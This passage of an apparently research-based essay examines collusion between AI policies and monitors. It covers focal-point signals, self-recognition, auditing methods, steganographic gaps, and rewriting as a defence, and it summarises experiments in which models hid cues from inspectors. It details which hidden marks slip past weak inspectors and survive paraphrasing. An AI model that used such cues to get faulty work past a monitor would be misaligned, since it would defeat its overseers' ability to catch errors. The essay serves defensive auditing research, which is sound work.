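| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.00% | 8.67% | 4.67% |

Most models did far worse when they had to hide the signal. gpt-oss-120b's score fell another 15 points after the inspector's filtering, so many of its successes relied on signals that a casual reader would notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 289 of the 300 pairs in the constrained condition, and on 275 after filtering.

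DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 23.33%, probably because the sender often didn't finish its descriptions, rather than because its receivers couldn't read its signals. It kept reconsidering how to hide the signal until it reached the limit of 2,500 tokens. It might have done better with a higher limit, so the score is weak evidence that the model can't signal covertly.

Shirnin and Kudelya also told senders to lead the receiver to the wrong word. Even after filtering, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on all 30 pairs, compared with 40% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 23.33% for gpt-oss-120b. The receiver's instructions had not changed, so this is largely the same task with the words swapped. But it does show that a receiver can follow a cue without being able to tell whether it is truthful.

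### Signals between model families

The same three models also tried to read each other's signals. The senders didn't know that a different model would read their descriptions. These are the filtered scores:

| Sender | Gemini 3.1 Pro reads | gpt-oss-120b reads | Qwen 3.6 Plus reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 70.00% | 53.33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.33% | 100% | 66.67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 60.00% | 40.00% | 100% |

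The table exaggerates the advantage of copies. It covers only 30 word pairs, which Shirnin and Kudelya chose because all three models had already succeeded on them with their own copies. The three scores of 100% therefore result from this selection. On the full set, gpt-oss-120b's filtered score with its own copies was only 38.67%.

The sample is also small. A score of 70% on 30 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 83%, and the lowest score, 40%, is barely distinguishable from guessing (25%). Still, most of the scores are clearly above 25%, so the models share at least some focal points. Gemini read gpt-oss-120b's signals correctly on 25 of the 30 pairs. Using a monitor from another model family would therefore not necessarily stop focal-point cues.

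### Why the game is easier than real collusion

Both copies knew they were playing a game, and the receiver's only task was to find the target. Shirnin and Kudelya caution that their results don't show that models would do this in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to coordinate. A real monitor would have to notice the cue while doing other work, without being told it was there.

The monitor would also have to cooperate. Schelling describes police arresting two accomplices before they have prepared an alibi, then questioning them separately. Each has to guess whether the other will confess or give an alibi, and which alibi. A policy that plants a cue takes a similar risk, since the monitor may report it. In the experiment, the instructions had already established that both copies would cooperate.

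In one respect, though, the game may be harder than real collusion. Shirnin and Kudelya used only two descriptions because, with three or more, a sender could make the target's description stand out. Two descriptions differ from each other equally, so the difference doesn't indicate which one is the target. But a monitor usually reads many outputs, and an unusual one can stand out.

The inspector was also much weaker than a serious auditor would be. It was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, instructed to read the descriptions like someone who knew nothing about the game. It flagged only statements of the answer, instructions to the reader, and phrases that obviously served only to point to the target. Shirnin and Kudelya checked 100 of its decisions by hand and found them consistent with these rules, but they acknowledge that some signals it passed could reasonably count as explicit. The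 filtered score therefore measures how often a signal gets past a casual reader.

### Asking fresh copies

The receiver in this experiment was a fresh copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro with no secret key, so an auditor who gave another copy the same descriptions and question should find the target about as often as the receiver did.

To apply this to a monitor, the auditor can give fresh copies the policy's task and ask how they would mark a faulty output for another copy to find. If many choose the same feature, the auditor can check whether it appears in the policy's real outputs. The auditor can also show fresh copies the real outputs and ask which ones another copy has marked. This may catch cues that a copy would recognise on sight but would not have thought of.

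The auditor can try many times, whereas the policy's cue works only if this particular monitor understands it. If half of all copies would think of a certain cue and the auditor asks five, the chance that none of them mentions it is only 3%. If only one copy in 20 would think of it, the auditor needs to ask about 60 copies to have a 95% chance of finding it, but a monitor that had to think of the cue itself would miss it 95% of the time. A monitor that recognises cues on sight would do better, so the auditor has reason to use both methods.

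Asking many copies also produces many false leads. Sixty copies might suggest dozens of features, and some of these will appear in the policy's outputs by chance. A copy that has to find a mark may also report one where none exists. The auditor should mix in texts that the policy didn't write and measure how often the copies report marks in them.

The copies need the same instructions and background information as the policy and the monitor. A small change in the instructions can make the same model choose a different option from the same list, as the question about Ontario shows. Anything else in the monitor's context, such as earlier messages or notes from previous tasks, could also affect which option it chooses.

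A copy might refuse to reveal the cue, especially if the model would collude. The auditor can present the question as a cooperative game, as Shirnin and Kudelya did, without mentioning an audit, though a capable model might guess the purpose. A strong model from another developer can serve as a second reader. It will probably miss more cues than a cooperative copy would, but it has less reason to protect the policy.

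The auditor should look at what the copies find in the text. Measuring the steganographic gap between the monitor and a fresh copy would not help, because both can read the cue.

### Obvious to a copy but unnoticed by others

A focal-point cue works only if the monitor finds it obvious and everyone else overlooks it. These conditions conflict, because whatever makes a feature stand out to the monitor may also make it stand out to other readers.

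Schelling mentions an experiment that creates the same problem for people. Two competing teams of three had to coordinate by telephone, but all six players shared one line, so each team heard everything the other said. The players weren't allowed to arrange codes in advance. A hint could help a team only if its members understood it and their opponents didn't.

Teammates can coordinate secretly without prior agreement if they share something that their opponents lack. Schelling writes that what stands out depends on "time and place and who the people are". Two people lost in a circular area might both walk to the centre. In an irregularly shaped area, only someone who knew mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity, so two mathematicians could meet where nobody else would think to search. Similarly, two copies of a model may find something obvious that a human reader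 would never notice.

The Gemini result suggests that the conflict between being obvious to a copy and unnoticed by others is weaker than it first appears. On 275 of 300 pairs, a copy of Gemini found the target both times and an inspector from another developer saw nothing wrong. A human reviewer skimming the policy's work might also miss such signals, but Shirnin and Kudelya didn't test this.

If an auditor has a copy of the model and the policy makes a cue subtler to hide it from that copy, the monitor also becomes less likely to notice the cue. The policy can avoid this only by using something that the monitor knows and the auditor's copy doesn't, which makes the cue depend on a shared secret.

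Shirnin and Kudelya's game could test this directly with a copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro as the inspector. The experimenters would tell the copy about the game and mix in descriptions by senders that had no target to signal. This would show how many of the 275 signals a copy that knows about the game can detect, and how often it reports a signal when there is none.

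## Working out whether recognition or a planted signal is the cause

Suppose an auditor finds that a monitor passes 90% of the faulty outputs from a policy that is the same model as the monitor, but only 40% of equally faulty outputs from other models. The monitor may be recognising the policy's style, or the policy may be planting a signal in the text for the monitor to find.

To help determine whether recognition or a planted signal is the cause, the auditor can give the same outputs to a monitor from another model family, change the information the policy has about who will read its work, and check which of the policy's outputs the monitor is lenient towards.

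| Comparison | Passive self-recognition | Shared-key mark | Focal-point cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from another family reads the same outputs | Leniency mostly disappears | Leniency disappears, unless the new reader has the key | Leniency shrinks but may not disappear |
| The policy expects a stranger, but a copy still reads | Leniency stays the same | Leniency falls | Leniency falls, unless the policy uses the same cue for every reader |
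| Which outputs benefit? | All those the monitor recognises | Only those the policy marked | Only those the policy marked |

These predictions are inferences from the definitions of the threats. Researchers have swapped readers and changed the stated reader in games, but apparently nobody has used the three comparisons to diagnose a lenient monitor.

### Giving the outputs to another reader

Replacing the monitor takes little work, because the auditor can reuse stored outputs. The new monitor may be better or worse at finding faults, so the auditor should again compare how often it passes the policy's faulty outputs and other models' faulty outputs. If it passes 45% of the policy's and 42% of the others', the excess has dropped from 50 points to 3.

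That result shows that the leniency depends on which model reads the text, but it doesn't identify the cause, because all three columns of the table predict a drop. Any excess leniency that remains with a reader from another family is also ambiguous. That reader could be following a planted signal, as readers from other families often could in the game by Shirnin and Kudelya, or it could favor the policy's writing style. The auditor therefore has to change something on the writer's side as well.

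### Changing whom the policy expects to read

The auditor gives the policy the same tasks twice, telling it once that a copy of itself will review the work and once that a model from a different developer will. The same monitor, a copy of the policy, actually reviews the work both times, and its instructions don't mention the author. If the monitor is only recognising the policy's habits, the policy's expectations shouldn't affect the result, because the habits are present in both conditions. A policy that plants signals for a copy has less reason to plant them when it expects another developer's model.

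This works only if the policy responds to what its instructions say about the reader. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) suggests that models can respond even when this information is false. In groups of nine to twenty-five, agents preferred to interact with those that carried their own model-family label. They still followed the labels when the experimenters shuffled them or replaced them with arbitrary ones. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. They contributed different amounts when told they were playing against themselves than when told they faced "another AI agent".

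Models differ in how they respond to information about their counterpart. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a score for how similar their counterpart was and found large differences in how they used it. The closest existing version of the auditor's comparison is in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, where some instructions said that the other player was an identical copy and others said "another person". The wording had a sizable effect on what the models wrote about the other player in their reasoning, but on average it had little effect on how often their answers matched. A policy could likewise mention the reader in its reasoning and still write the same text.

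Suppose the auditor collects 400 faulty outputs in each condition, and the monitor passes 360 of them, or 90%, when the policy expects a copy. The standard error of the difference between two pass rates is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates and n is the number of outputs in each condition.

| Pass rate when the policy expects a stranger | Difference | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
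|---|---|---|---|
| 89% (356 of 400) | 1 point | 2.2 points | −3 to 5 points |
| 72% (288 of 400) | 18 points | 2.7 points | 13 to 23 points |

A pass rate of 89% fits passive recognition, since the difference is less than half its standard error, but it doesn't rule out a signal that the policy uses only occasionally. With 400 outputs per condition, the auditor has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7 points. The same chance of detecting a difference of 2 points would require about 3,800 outputs per condition. The policy may also have ignored the instructions, or used a cue that it expected any reader to notice.

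A pass rate of 72% means that the policy changed something, but most of the leniency is still unexplained, because 72% is 32 points above the 40% pass rate for other models' faulty outputs. Recognition could account for those 32 points and a signal for the other 18, so the auditor may have found both problems.

### Innocent reasons for a difference

Language models, like human writers, adjust to their readers without hiding anything. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (*AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, 2026) ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 on whether AI has consciousness, changing only what the agents were told about observers. Between the first and last rounds, the variety of the agents' vocabulary rose by an average of 24% to 25% when they were told that somebody was evaluating them, whether or not university researchers were mentioned. The average rise was 22% when the stated evaluator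 was an automated AI system, and 18% when the agents were told they had a human audience that was not evaluating them. The evidence for the vocabulary effect is fairly weak (p = 0.031), but the evidence that message length changed is much stronger (p < 0.001).

A change in style could affect the monitor's verdicts by itself. For example, if the policy writes more naturally for a copy, the copy may recognise its text more easily. The auditor can test this by asking the monitor, in a separate conversation, which texts are its own. If the monitor recognises outputs from both conditions equally well but passes 18 points fewer from one, a change in recognition probably doesn't explain the gap.

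The policy could also produce different faults for different readers. When it expects a copy to read the work, it might deliberately make mistakes that copies tend to miss, without planting a signal. The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing the fault in advance and having the policy write the rest of the work around it, so that both conditions contain the same fault.

Two further checks are worth the expense:

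- The auditor can name several different strangers. If the monitor passes 72% of the outputs meant for one and 84% of those meant for another, the policy adapts to all its readers, and the difference between copy and stranger means less.
- A monitor from another family can read both sets of outputs. If its pass rate also falls by 18 points, the faults probably became easier for everyone to see.

If only the copy's verdicts change, a planted signal becomes more likely. Auditors should also change the policy's instructions and the monitor's instructions separately, because if both change together, a shift in the pass rate could come from either. Khullar and colleagues used the corresponding control on the reader's side by keeping the judged work fixed and changing only its attribution.

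### Checking which outputs benefit

Recognition applies to both sound and faulty work, whereas a planted signal can be limited to chosen outputs. The auditor should therefore also check how the monitor scores the policy's sound work. If those scores are unusually high too, recognition is the simpler explanation. Recognition can vary between summaries and code, so the auditor should compare outputs from the same kind of task.

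A stricter test uses faults added after the policy has finished its outputs. The auditor takes sound outputs and makes one small change to each, such as reversing an inequality in a program. The policy had no reason to mark these outputs as faulty. If the monitor passes 88% of them, close to its 90% pass rate for the policy's own faulty outputs, it is lenient towards the policy's work in general. If it passes only 42%, its leniency depends on something specific to the policy's own faulty outputs.

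A planted signal isn't the only possible explanation, because a policy that introduces a fault on purpose may hide it better than the auditor does. A monitor from another model family can test this. If it misses the policy's faults and the auditor's equally often, better concealment doesn't explain why a copy of the policy treats them differently. The auditor should also keep its changes very small, since the copy might notice a passage that its own model would not have written.

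### Why a steganographic gap does not settle it

Measuring the steganographic gap, which is how much more the monitor gains from a text than a comparable model without the code, may not replace these comparisons. A monitor that is a copy of the policy may understand the policy's habits better than a different model does. For example, a policy might habitually write "this should work" when it hasn't run the tests and "this works" when it has. A copy with the same habit might infer that a program described with "this should work" is riskier, while a different model might see no difference. The copy would then gain more from the text even though the policy had planted no signal.

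Anwar and colleagues prove that a gap between two readers' performance can arise without a hidden message. In their example, a reader sees either 0 or 1 plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and has to guess the original number. A reader that answers "1" whenever the noisy value is above ½ is right 69% of the time, while a weaker reader that can only answer "1" is right 50% of the time. The 19-point gap comes entirely from the difference in ability.

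Stronger sentinels help rule out a difference in ability. But they may be unfamiliar with the policy's habits, so familiarity could still explain any gap that remains.

A model's familiarity with a text also seems to be a matter of degree. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Llama-3.1-70B's predictions were most confident when it read its own text in its default assistant persona. They were slightly less confident when writer and reader shared another persona, and less confident still when their personas differed. Text from a different model always reduced its confidence, by varying amounts. This suggests that familiarity can vary even between copies of the same model, although predicting a text confidently isn't the same as getting useful information from it.

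A gap between the monitor and a fresh copy with the same persona and general instructions is more informative. Both copies have the same habits, so the monitor's advantage probably comes from something else in its context, such as a convention in its instructions or in notes from earlier tasks. Finding no gap proves little, because a fresh copy would also understand a focal-point cue or a code learned in training.

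### Three ambiguous results

Three findings by Anwar and colleagues show how hard it is to infer a cause from the gap.

In the loan experiment, training rewarded the model for matching its tone to the applicant's nationality. The gap was still not positive, because the untrained version could use the tone as well. An auditor would have been wrong to take the lack of a positive gap as evidence that the tone was just harmless style.

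Neither version could work out an applicant's nationality from the summaries; they were right only 44% and 46% of the time. A model can therefore produce a cue without being able to identify what it stands for, which makes asking the monitor about a suspected signal less reliable. Further training might change this result. In the earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues that this one was based on, the model also began with a tone that anyone could read, but after much more training it switched to a private code that did produce a gap.

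The sentinels related to the receiver are ambiguous in a different way. After GPT-4.1 had learned to write its reasoning in a cipher, each sentinel had to find the secret input that would trigger a backdoor in a program. These are the normalised gaps, where 1 means that the sentinel gained nothing from the text:

| Training examples | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
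| 2,000 | −0.11 | −0.02 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 4,000 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 6,000 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

Shared habits could explain why the relatives of the trained model gained much more from its text than GPT-5 did. But GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often returned empty answers to the enciphered text, even when the instructions described the task as decoding, so GPT-5's gap of 1.00 may reflect refusal more than inability. The cipher also left numbers unchanged, and the secret inputs in the published examples are mostly numbers, so the GPT-4.1 sentinels may have found some of them without decoding the words. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that related models read each other's text better, but it clearly shows that the choice of sentinel can make the same text look almost open or completely secret.

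The odd wording in o3's reasoning could be a habit or a code. An auditor could check whether the strange words become more common when the model has something to hide, and whether they help a copy of the model more than a different model. Even if both were true, the words could be a habit that appears on difficult problems and that copies happen to understand.

### Signals that look like style

If a policy puts the same signal in every output, the comparisons will give the same results as passive recognition, because the monitor is lenient towards every output regardless of who the policy expects to read it. The monitor can't use such a signal to identify faulty outputs, so the signal does roughly the same damage as recognition. It could still matter if it prompts the monitor to look for a second, rarer cue.

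The comparisons can show that the policy's text depends on the expected reader and that the monitor's verdict depends on the text, but they can't show what the policy intended. Training could produce both effects without the policy planning to deceive anyone, as the loan experiment suggests. An auditor who finds both effects can report that the policy adapts its faulty work to a copy and that the copy passes more of it as a result, but calling this a planted signal is still an inference about why the policy does it.

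## Removing either by rewriting the text

A developer who can't tell whether recognition or a planted signal is at work can try to remove both by having another model rewrite the policy's text before the monitor reads it. Only the monitor's copy needs to change, so users still get the original. Whether this works depends on how much of the recognisable style or planted signal survives the rewrite. The rewrite must also preserve any fault that the monitor should find.

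The lightest edit replaces a few words with synonyms. A paraphrase rewords every sentence, and round-trip translation puts the text into another language and back. A style change rewrites the text in a particular register, such as that of a company's annual report, and a summary keeps only the main points. All of these edits are meant to keep at least the main content, because the monitor needs it, so none can reliably remove a cue that lies in the content.

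### Why partial rewriting leaves a usable trace

Suppose each word of a text provides an average of 0.02 nats of evidence that the monitor's own model wrote it, meaning the word is about 2% more likely in that model's writing than in another model's. A 200-word text then provides 4 nats. If half of all texts come from the monitor's model, the odds that this one does are e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1. A rewrite that removes three quarters of the evidence leaves 1 nat, so the odds are still about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

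| Share of evidence removed | Odds left in 200 words | Odds left in 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 to 1 | 485 million to 1 |
| 75% | 2.7 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.5 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 95% | 1.2 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

Longer texts need much more thorough rewriting, and so do batches of short texts if the monitor knows they all have the same author. Ten rewritten texts that each retain 1 nat of evidence add up to 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to 1.

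The same arithmetic applies to a planted signal that the policy spreads thinly over a text. If the policy instead puts the whole signal in one place, a rewrite that changes three quarters of the wording will leave the signal at full strength in about a quarter of the texts.

These odds assume that each word adds independent evidence and that an ideal reader uses all of it correctly. Real monitors seem to use much less of that evidence. When St. Amand and colleagues tested models on single texts of equal quality, the models were right about 54% of the time, or odds of about 1.2 to 1. A modest edit might reduce such a monitor to guessing, even if a better reader could still identify the author.

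### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng tried the lightest edit on judges that compared their own answer to a reading question with a competitor's answer. Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, avoiding very common words and words from the question. There was reason to think such a small change might be enough to disrupt self-recognition, because methods for detecting machine-written text rely on the fact that small edits affect a text's predictability most for the model that wrote it.

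The judges became worse at recognising their own answers in the harmful cases, where their own answer was wrong and the other was right. The stronger models changed most. The judges also chose their own wrong answers less often (p < 0.01). In a 200-word text with 4 nats of evidence, two average words would account for only 0.04 nats. But these answers were an option and a short reason, so two words made up a larger share of the text.

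Mahbub and Feng repeated the experiment with four more judges. The verdicts in the table come only from the harmful cases, while the recognition figures cover all pairs.

| Judge | Correct verdicts, original | Correct verdicts, edited | Recognition, original | Recognition, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
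| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Even after the edit, three of the four models still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mistral improved most, but it had hardly ever recognised its own answers before the edit, so lower recognition probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

The edit might simply have made the judge's answer worse. To check this, Mahbub and Feng gave edited pairs to judges that had written neither answer, and these judges changed their preferences much less than the judges that had written one. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the edit, with five people rating each pair, and the raters saw no difference in quality. Mahbub and Feng suggest choosing edits that change a judge's preferences a lot when one of the answers is its own and very little when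 neither is.

An edit that makes a judge less likely to choose its own answer can also make it reject that answer when it is right. Across cases where the judge's own answer was right and cases where it was wrong, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, including by 5.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and by 1.1% for Llama-4-Maverick, two of the larger judges that had shown harmful self-preference. DeepSeek-V3's own answer was right in about two thirds of its comparisons, so the edits could overturn more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

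### Restyling code

For code, Mahbub and Feng had another model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, change the programming style and leave the comments alone. For example, it might replace a loop with a single expression that produces the same result. They ran the original and rewritten versions on the test cases for each problem and discarded the 2% whose outputs differed. The judges were Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, and each compared its own faulty solutions with correct ones by six other models.

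On average, restyling reduced recognition and improved accuracy, but the results varied between competitors. Across the 12 combinations of judge and competitor, accuracy rose in eight and stayed the same in four. Recognition fell in seven, stayed the same in three and rose in two. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%.

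Some of the samples were probably tiny, since one extra correct verdict out of six would produce Llama-3.3-70B's improvement from 66.7% to 83.3% against Llama-3.2. The experiment is reasonable evidence that restyling the code helps these two judges, but weak evidence that it helps by hiding who wrote it.

### When both answers have the same style

Substituting a few synonyms helps, but removing every difference in style increased both recognition and harmful self-preference. Mahbub and Feng tested this by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers sounded like the judge.

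Without style as a cue, the judge apparently relied on which answer it agreed with. No paraphrase that preserves meaning can remove this effect, because the disagreement between the answers is part of their meaning.

However, a developer would normally make a quite different edit. This one gave the competitor's answer the judge's style and left the judge's own answer as it was, whereas a developer would want to take that style out of the policy's work. A closer test would have a third model paraphrase both answers, which Mahbub and Feng did not try. Their results do show that the monitor's own model is a poor choice of rewriter, because it can add the style that the developer wants to remove.

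Rewriting also can't help a monitor that reads one output at a time if the monitor has the same mistaken judgment as the policy, because it will approve the faulty work in any wording.

### What an outside classifier can still recognise

A classifier trained to identify which model wrote a text measures more directly how much evidence remains after a rewrite. The results of two studies seem to conflict on how much remains.

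Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model to identify which model wrote a response, and tested it on another 1,000. Its accuracy was 97.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 91.4% after another language model paraphrased the responses, 91.8% after they were translated into Chinese, and 58.1% after they were summarized in one paragraph.

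Paraphrasing removed so little partly because these texts contain several kinds of evidence about their author, and one kind can be enough to identify it. When the words of each response were shuffled, a classifier still scored 88.9%, so word choice alone identifies the author most of the time. When only the formatting was left, such as headings, bullet points and bold type, a classifier scored 73.1%. The models also differ in what they include, with GPT-4o tending to explain things in depth and Claude tending to be brief and direct, and a faithful paraphrase keeps that difference.

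Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, found a much bigger drop in October. He used texts about financial risk by seven models, so guessing would be right 14% of the time. The rewriting model knew that somebody would try to identify the source by style, but it had no access to the classifiers. In one condition, which Armstrong calls generic evasion, its instructions were to make identification harder. These are the scores of two classifiers that had seen only original texts in training:

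| Edit | Word-frequency classifier | Neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Round-trip translation | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Generic evasion | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Change of style | 29.0% | 9.4% |

Round-trip translation removed the least evidence, although it sounds more drastic than a paraphrase. A translator tries to stay close to the original wording, which may be why so much of the evidence survives. Asking the rewriter to evade detection worked only slightly better than asking for an ordinary paraphrase. Rewriting every text in the style of the risk sections in American companies' annual reports removed the most.

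Sun and colleagues trained their classifiers on rewritten texts, so the classifiers could learn which features survive rewriting. Armstrong's had learned only from the originals. He also tried training on rewritten texts, using a third classifier that counts short sequences of characters. It identified 51.0% of the paraphrased texts when trained only on originals, and 99.8% when its training included paraphrases. For changes of style, the figure rose from 49.0% to 99.3%. The rewritten texts evidently still contained the evidence, but in a form that the classifier had not learned to recognize from the originals alone.

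The classifier also worked on types of rewriting it hadn't seen in training. When Armstrong trained it on three of the four types and tested it on the fourth, it scored 83.4% on changes of style and at least 99.7% on each of the others. These scores may be slightly inflated. For the paraphrases, he used a rewriter from a different family than the source model. If this meant different rewriters for different sources, a retrained classifier could partly have learned to recognise the rewriter.

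A rewrite can also make one model's text look like another's. The neural classifier's accuracy after a change of style was 9.4%, below the 14% expected from guessing, so the new style was misleading it. In another test, Armstrong let a classifier return several possible sources, or none, when it was unsure. It nearly always did so for paraphrased texts, but it named a single wrong model for 41% of restyled texts. If a monitor reacted the same way, a change of style could shift its leniency from the policy's work to another model's.

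### Why a classifier is not the monitor

A classifier learns from thousands of texts labelled with their authors. A monitor normally has no such training, so it may miss evidence that a classifier finds easily. A rewrite could therefore stop a monitor from recognising the policy's text but still leave enough evidence for a classifier to identify the policy.

The monitor may also recognise a text that an outside classifier can't. Its predictions depend on how familiar the text is, and a classifier that only counts words doesn't have access to those predictions. A developer who takes the classifier's failure as proof that the monitor can't recognise the text could be wrong.

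A classifier trained on rewritten texts shows whether the author is still identifiable in principle. Researchers can measure how rewriting affects the monitor itself by asking it which rewritten texts are its own and by comparing its verdicts on faulty work before and after rewriting. If the monitor will be trained further on rewritten outputs, the classifier's result matters more, because the monitor could also learn the patterns that survive rewriting.

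When compared with human-written paragraphs, the models' texts were still recognised almost perfectly by Armstrong's detector after every kind of rewriting (an AUROC above 0.9999). This was a fairly easy test, because the human texts were extracts from company filings and the models' texts were summaries. Still, the result suggests that rewriting can hide which model wrote a text without hiding that a model wrote it. A monitor that is lenient towards machine-written work in general would probably remain lenient after rewriting.

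### Marks in words and marks in meaning

Rewriting easily removes a planted mark that depends on particular words, because the rewriter replaces words without knowing which ones matter. A mark in the meaning is much harder to remove. If a policy signals through how favourably it describes something, a faithful rewrite will preserve the signal. In Anwar and colleagues' tests of six codes, even aggressive paraphrasing left two nearly intact for this reason.

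In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) measured how well rewriting destroys marks in the wording. They hid messages in two small models' responses through the choice among likely next tokens, the choice between synonyms, or invisible characters. For each method, they had 104 responses whose messages a receiver could read perfectly. Another small model, Gemma-2-2B, then rewrote the responses, while a simple filter deleted the invisible characters.

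They compared rewriting every text with rewriting only those a detector flagged. The detector had a sensitive setting and a strict one meant to keep false alarms near 1%. Every row of the table except the last gives the number of messages, out of 104, that the receiver could no longer fully recover.

| | Every text treated | Flagged texts only, sensitive setting | Flagged texts only, strict setting |
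|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in token choices | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Messages in synonyms | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Messages in invisible characters | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Harmless texts altered, out of 104 | 104 | 35 | 1 |

Rewriting almost always broke the synonym messages, but the detector flagged only one of them on its strict setting. A developer who rewrites only the texts it flags will therefore leave well-hidden marks in place. To get the protection that rewriting can offer, the developer has to rewrite every text.

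The token-choice messages had one bit for every token of text, so a single error made the receiver fail even if the rest of the message got through. Very little seems to have survived the rewriting, though. Of the 946 bits that the receiver still read from the rewritten texts, 469 were correct, about what guessing would give. The synonym messages had only one to four bits, which makes them a better model of a mark that means "pass this one", and nearly all of them failed too.

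But the senders didn't repeat their messages. If a policy puts the same one-bit mark in 20 places and rewriting destroys each with a probability of 75%, all 20 disappear only 0.3% of the time, and five survive on average. The monitor would still have to distinguish those five from ordinary wording, which is harder the more common the marked feature is in normal text.

### When the sender adapts

A sender that learns which messages arrive can switch to a method that survives rewriting. Dimgba and Williams simulated this over four rounds with 48 responses, using the sensitive detector. In the last round, senders that switched between token choices and synonyms after a failure delivered 19 bits, compared with 10 for senders that never changed their method. Every message that arrived intact used synonyms, which the detector often missed. However, the gain came from only six of the 48 responses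 and wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Randomly varying the rewrites gave no clear advantage.

These senders could only choose from a fixed list. In 2025, Mathew and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to develop hidden communication under oversight and paraphrasing. According to Dimgba and Williams's summary, neither defence consistently prevented the models from communicating. In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt had found that paraphrasing could substantially restrict hidden communication in the settings they tested.

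The results probably differ because a policy trained with a paraphraser in place is rewarded only for codes that survive paraphrasing, such as those carried by the content rather than by a single word. A developer who trains a policy this way could therefore produce codes that the paraphraser can't remove. Testing the paraphraser only on codes from before that training would then make it look more effective than it is.

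### Watermarks after paraphrasing

A common type of watermark for machine-written text slightly raises the frequency of certain words, and a detector with the key counts those words. Dimgba and Williams cite results by Kirchenbauer and colleagues from 2023 and 2024 in which such watermarks remained detectable after people or machines paraphrased the text, if enough text was available.

An invented example shows why the amount of text matters. Suppose the favoured words make up 50% of ordinary text and 70% of watermarked text, and paraphrasing brings their share down to 55%. The strength of the remaining evidence is

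z = (share found − share expected) / √[share expected × (1 − share expected) / n]

where n is the number of words and z is the excess in standard errors. For 200 words, z is only 1.4, which could easily be chance. For 2,000 words it is 4.5, which would happen by chance only a few times in a million. Paraphrasing has removed three quarters of the excess in both cases.

A message to a monitor might not survive as well. A watermark detector only has to decide whether the mark is there, and software does the counting, whereas a monitor would have to notice a five-point difference in word frequency while reading the text for another purpose. To single out faulty outputs, the policy would also have to mark each one, and a short output may not contain enough words for the mark to survive a paraphrase.

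### What paraphrasing did to cooperating agents

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested paraphrasing in ChatDev, a system in which several AI agents work together to write software. The agents had to develop five small games, with ten attempts at each. In one version of the test, a paraphraser reworded their messages without seeing the context, and in another it took the context into account.

| Outcome of 50 attempts | No paraphrasing | Without context | With context |
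|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Partial success | 19 | 16 | 14 |
| Failure | 16 | 30 | 33 |

The drop from 15 successes to 4 is too large to put down to chance (about three standard errors), but the difference between 4 and 3 could easily be chance. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that hidden channels remained open despite the paraphrasing, but don't say how much information could still get through. They conclude that simple paraphrasing is not an acceptable defence in realistic settings, because its drawbacks are too great for what it achieves.

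Paraphrasing should do less damage when it is done for a monitor. ChatDev's agents had to build on each other's messages, so a mistake in one message could spoil all the later work. A monitor only reads and scores, and the paraphrase it reads never gets back into the product. The open channels are more worrying for monitoring, since they suggest that a developer could accept the damage and still not get the protection.

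### A paraphraser that exposes the code

Paraphrasing can make a hidden message harmless by destroying it or by turning it into plain language that everyone can read. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to do the latter.

They used the model that tracked coin flips with four code words. They trained a small paraphraser, Qwen2.5-3B, with reinforcement learning to reduce the steganographic gap between that model and one without the code. The training penalised any paraphrase that changed the coded model's answer, so the paraphraser couldn't succeed just by scrambling the text. For comparison, they trained a second paraphraser only to preserve the answer.

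Only the first paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, and it did so by exposing the hidden information rather than removing it. The model with the code gained about as much from the text as before, while the model without the code gained far more.

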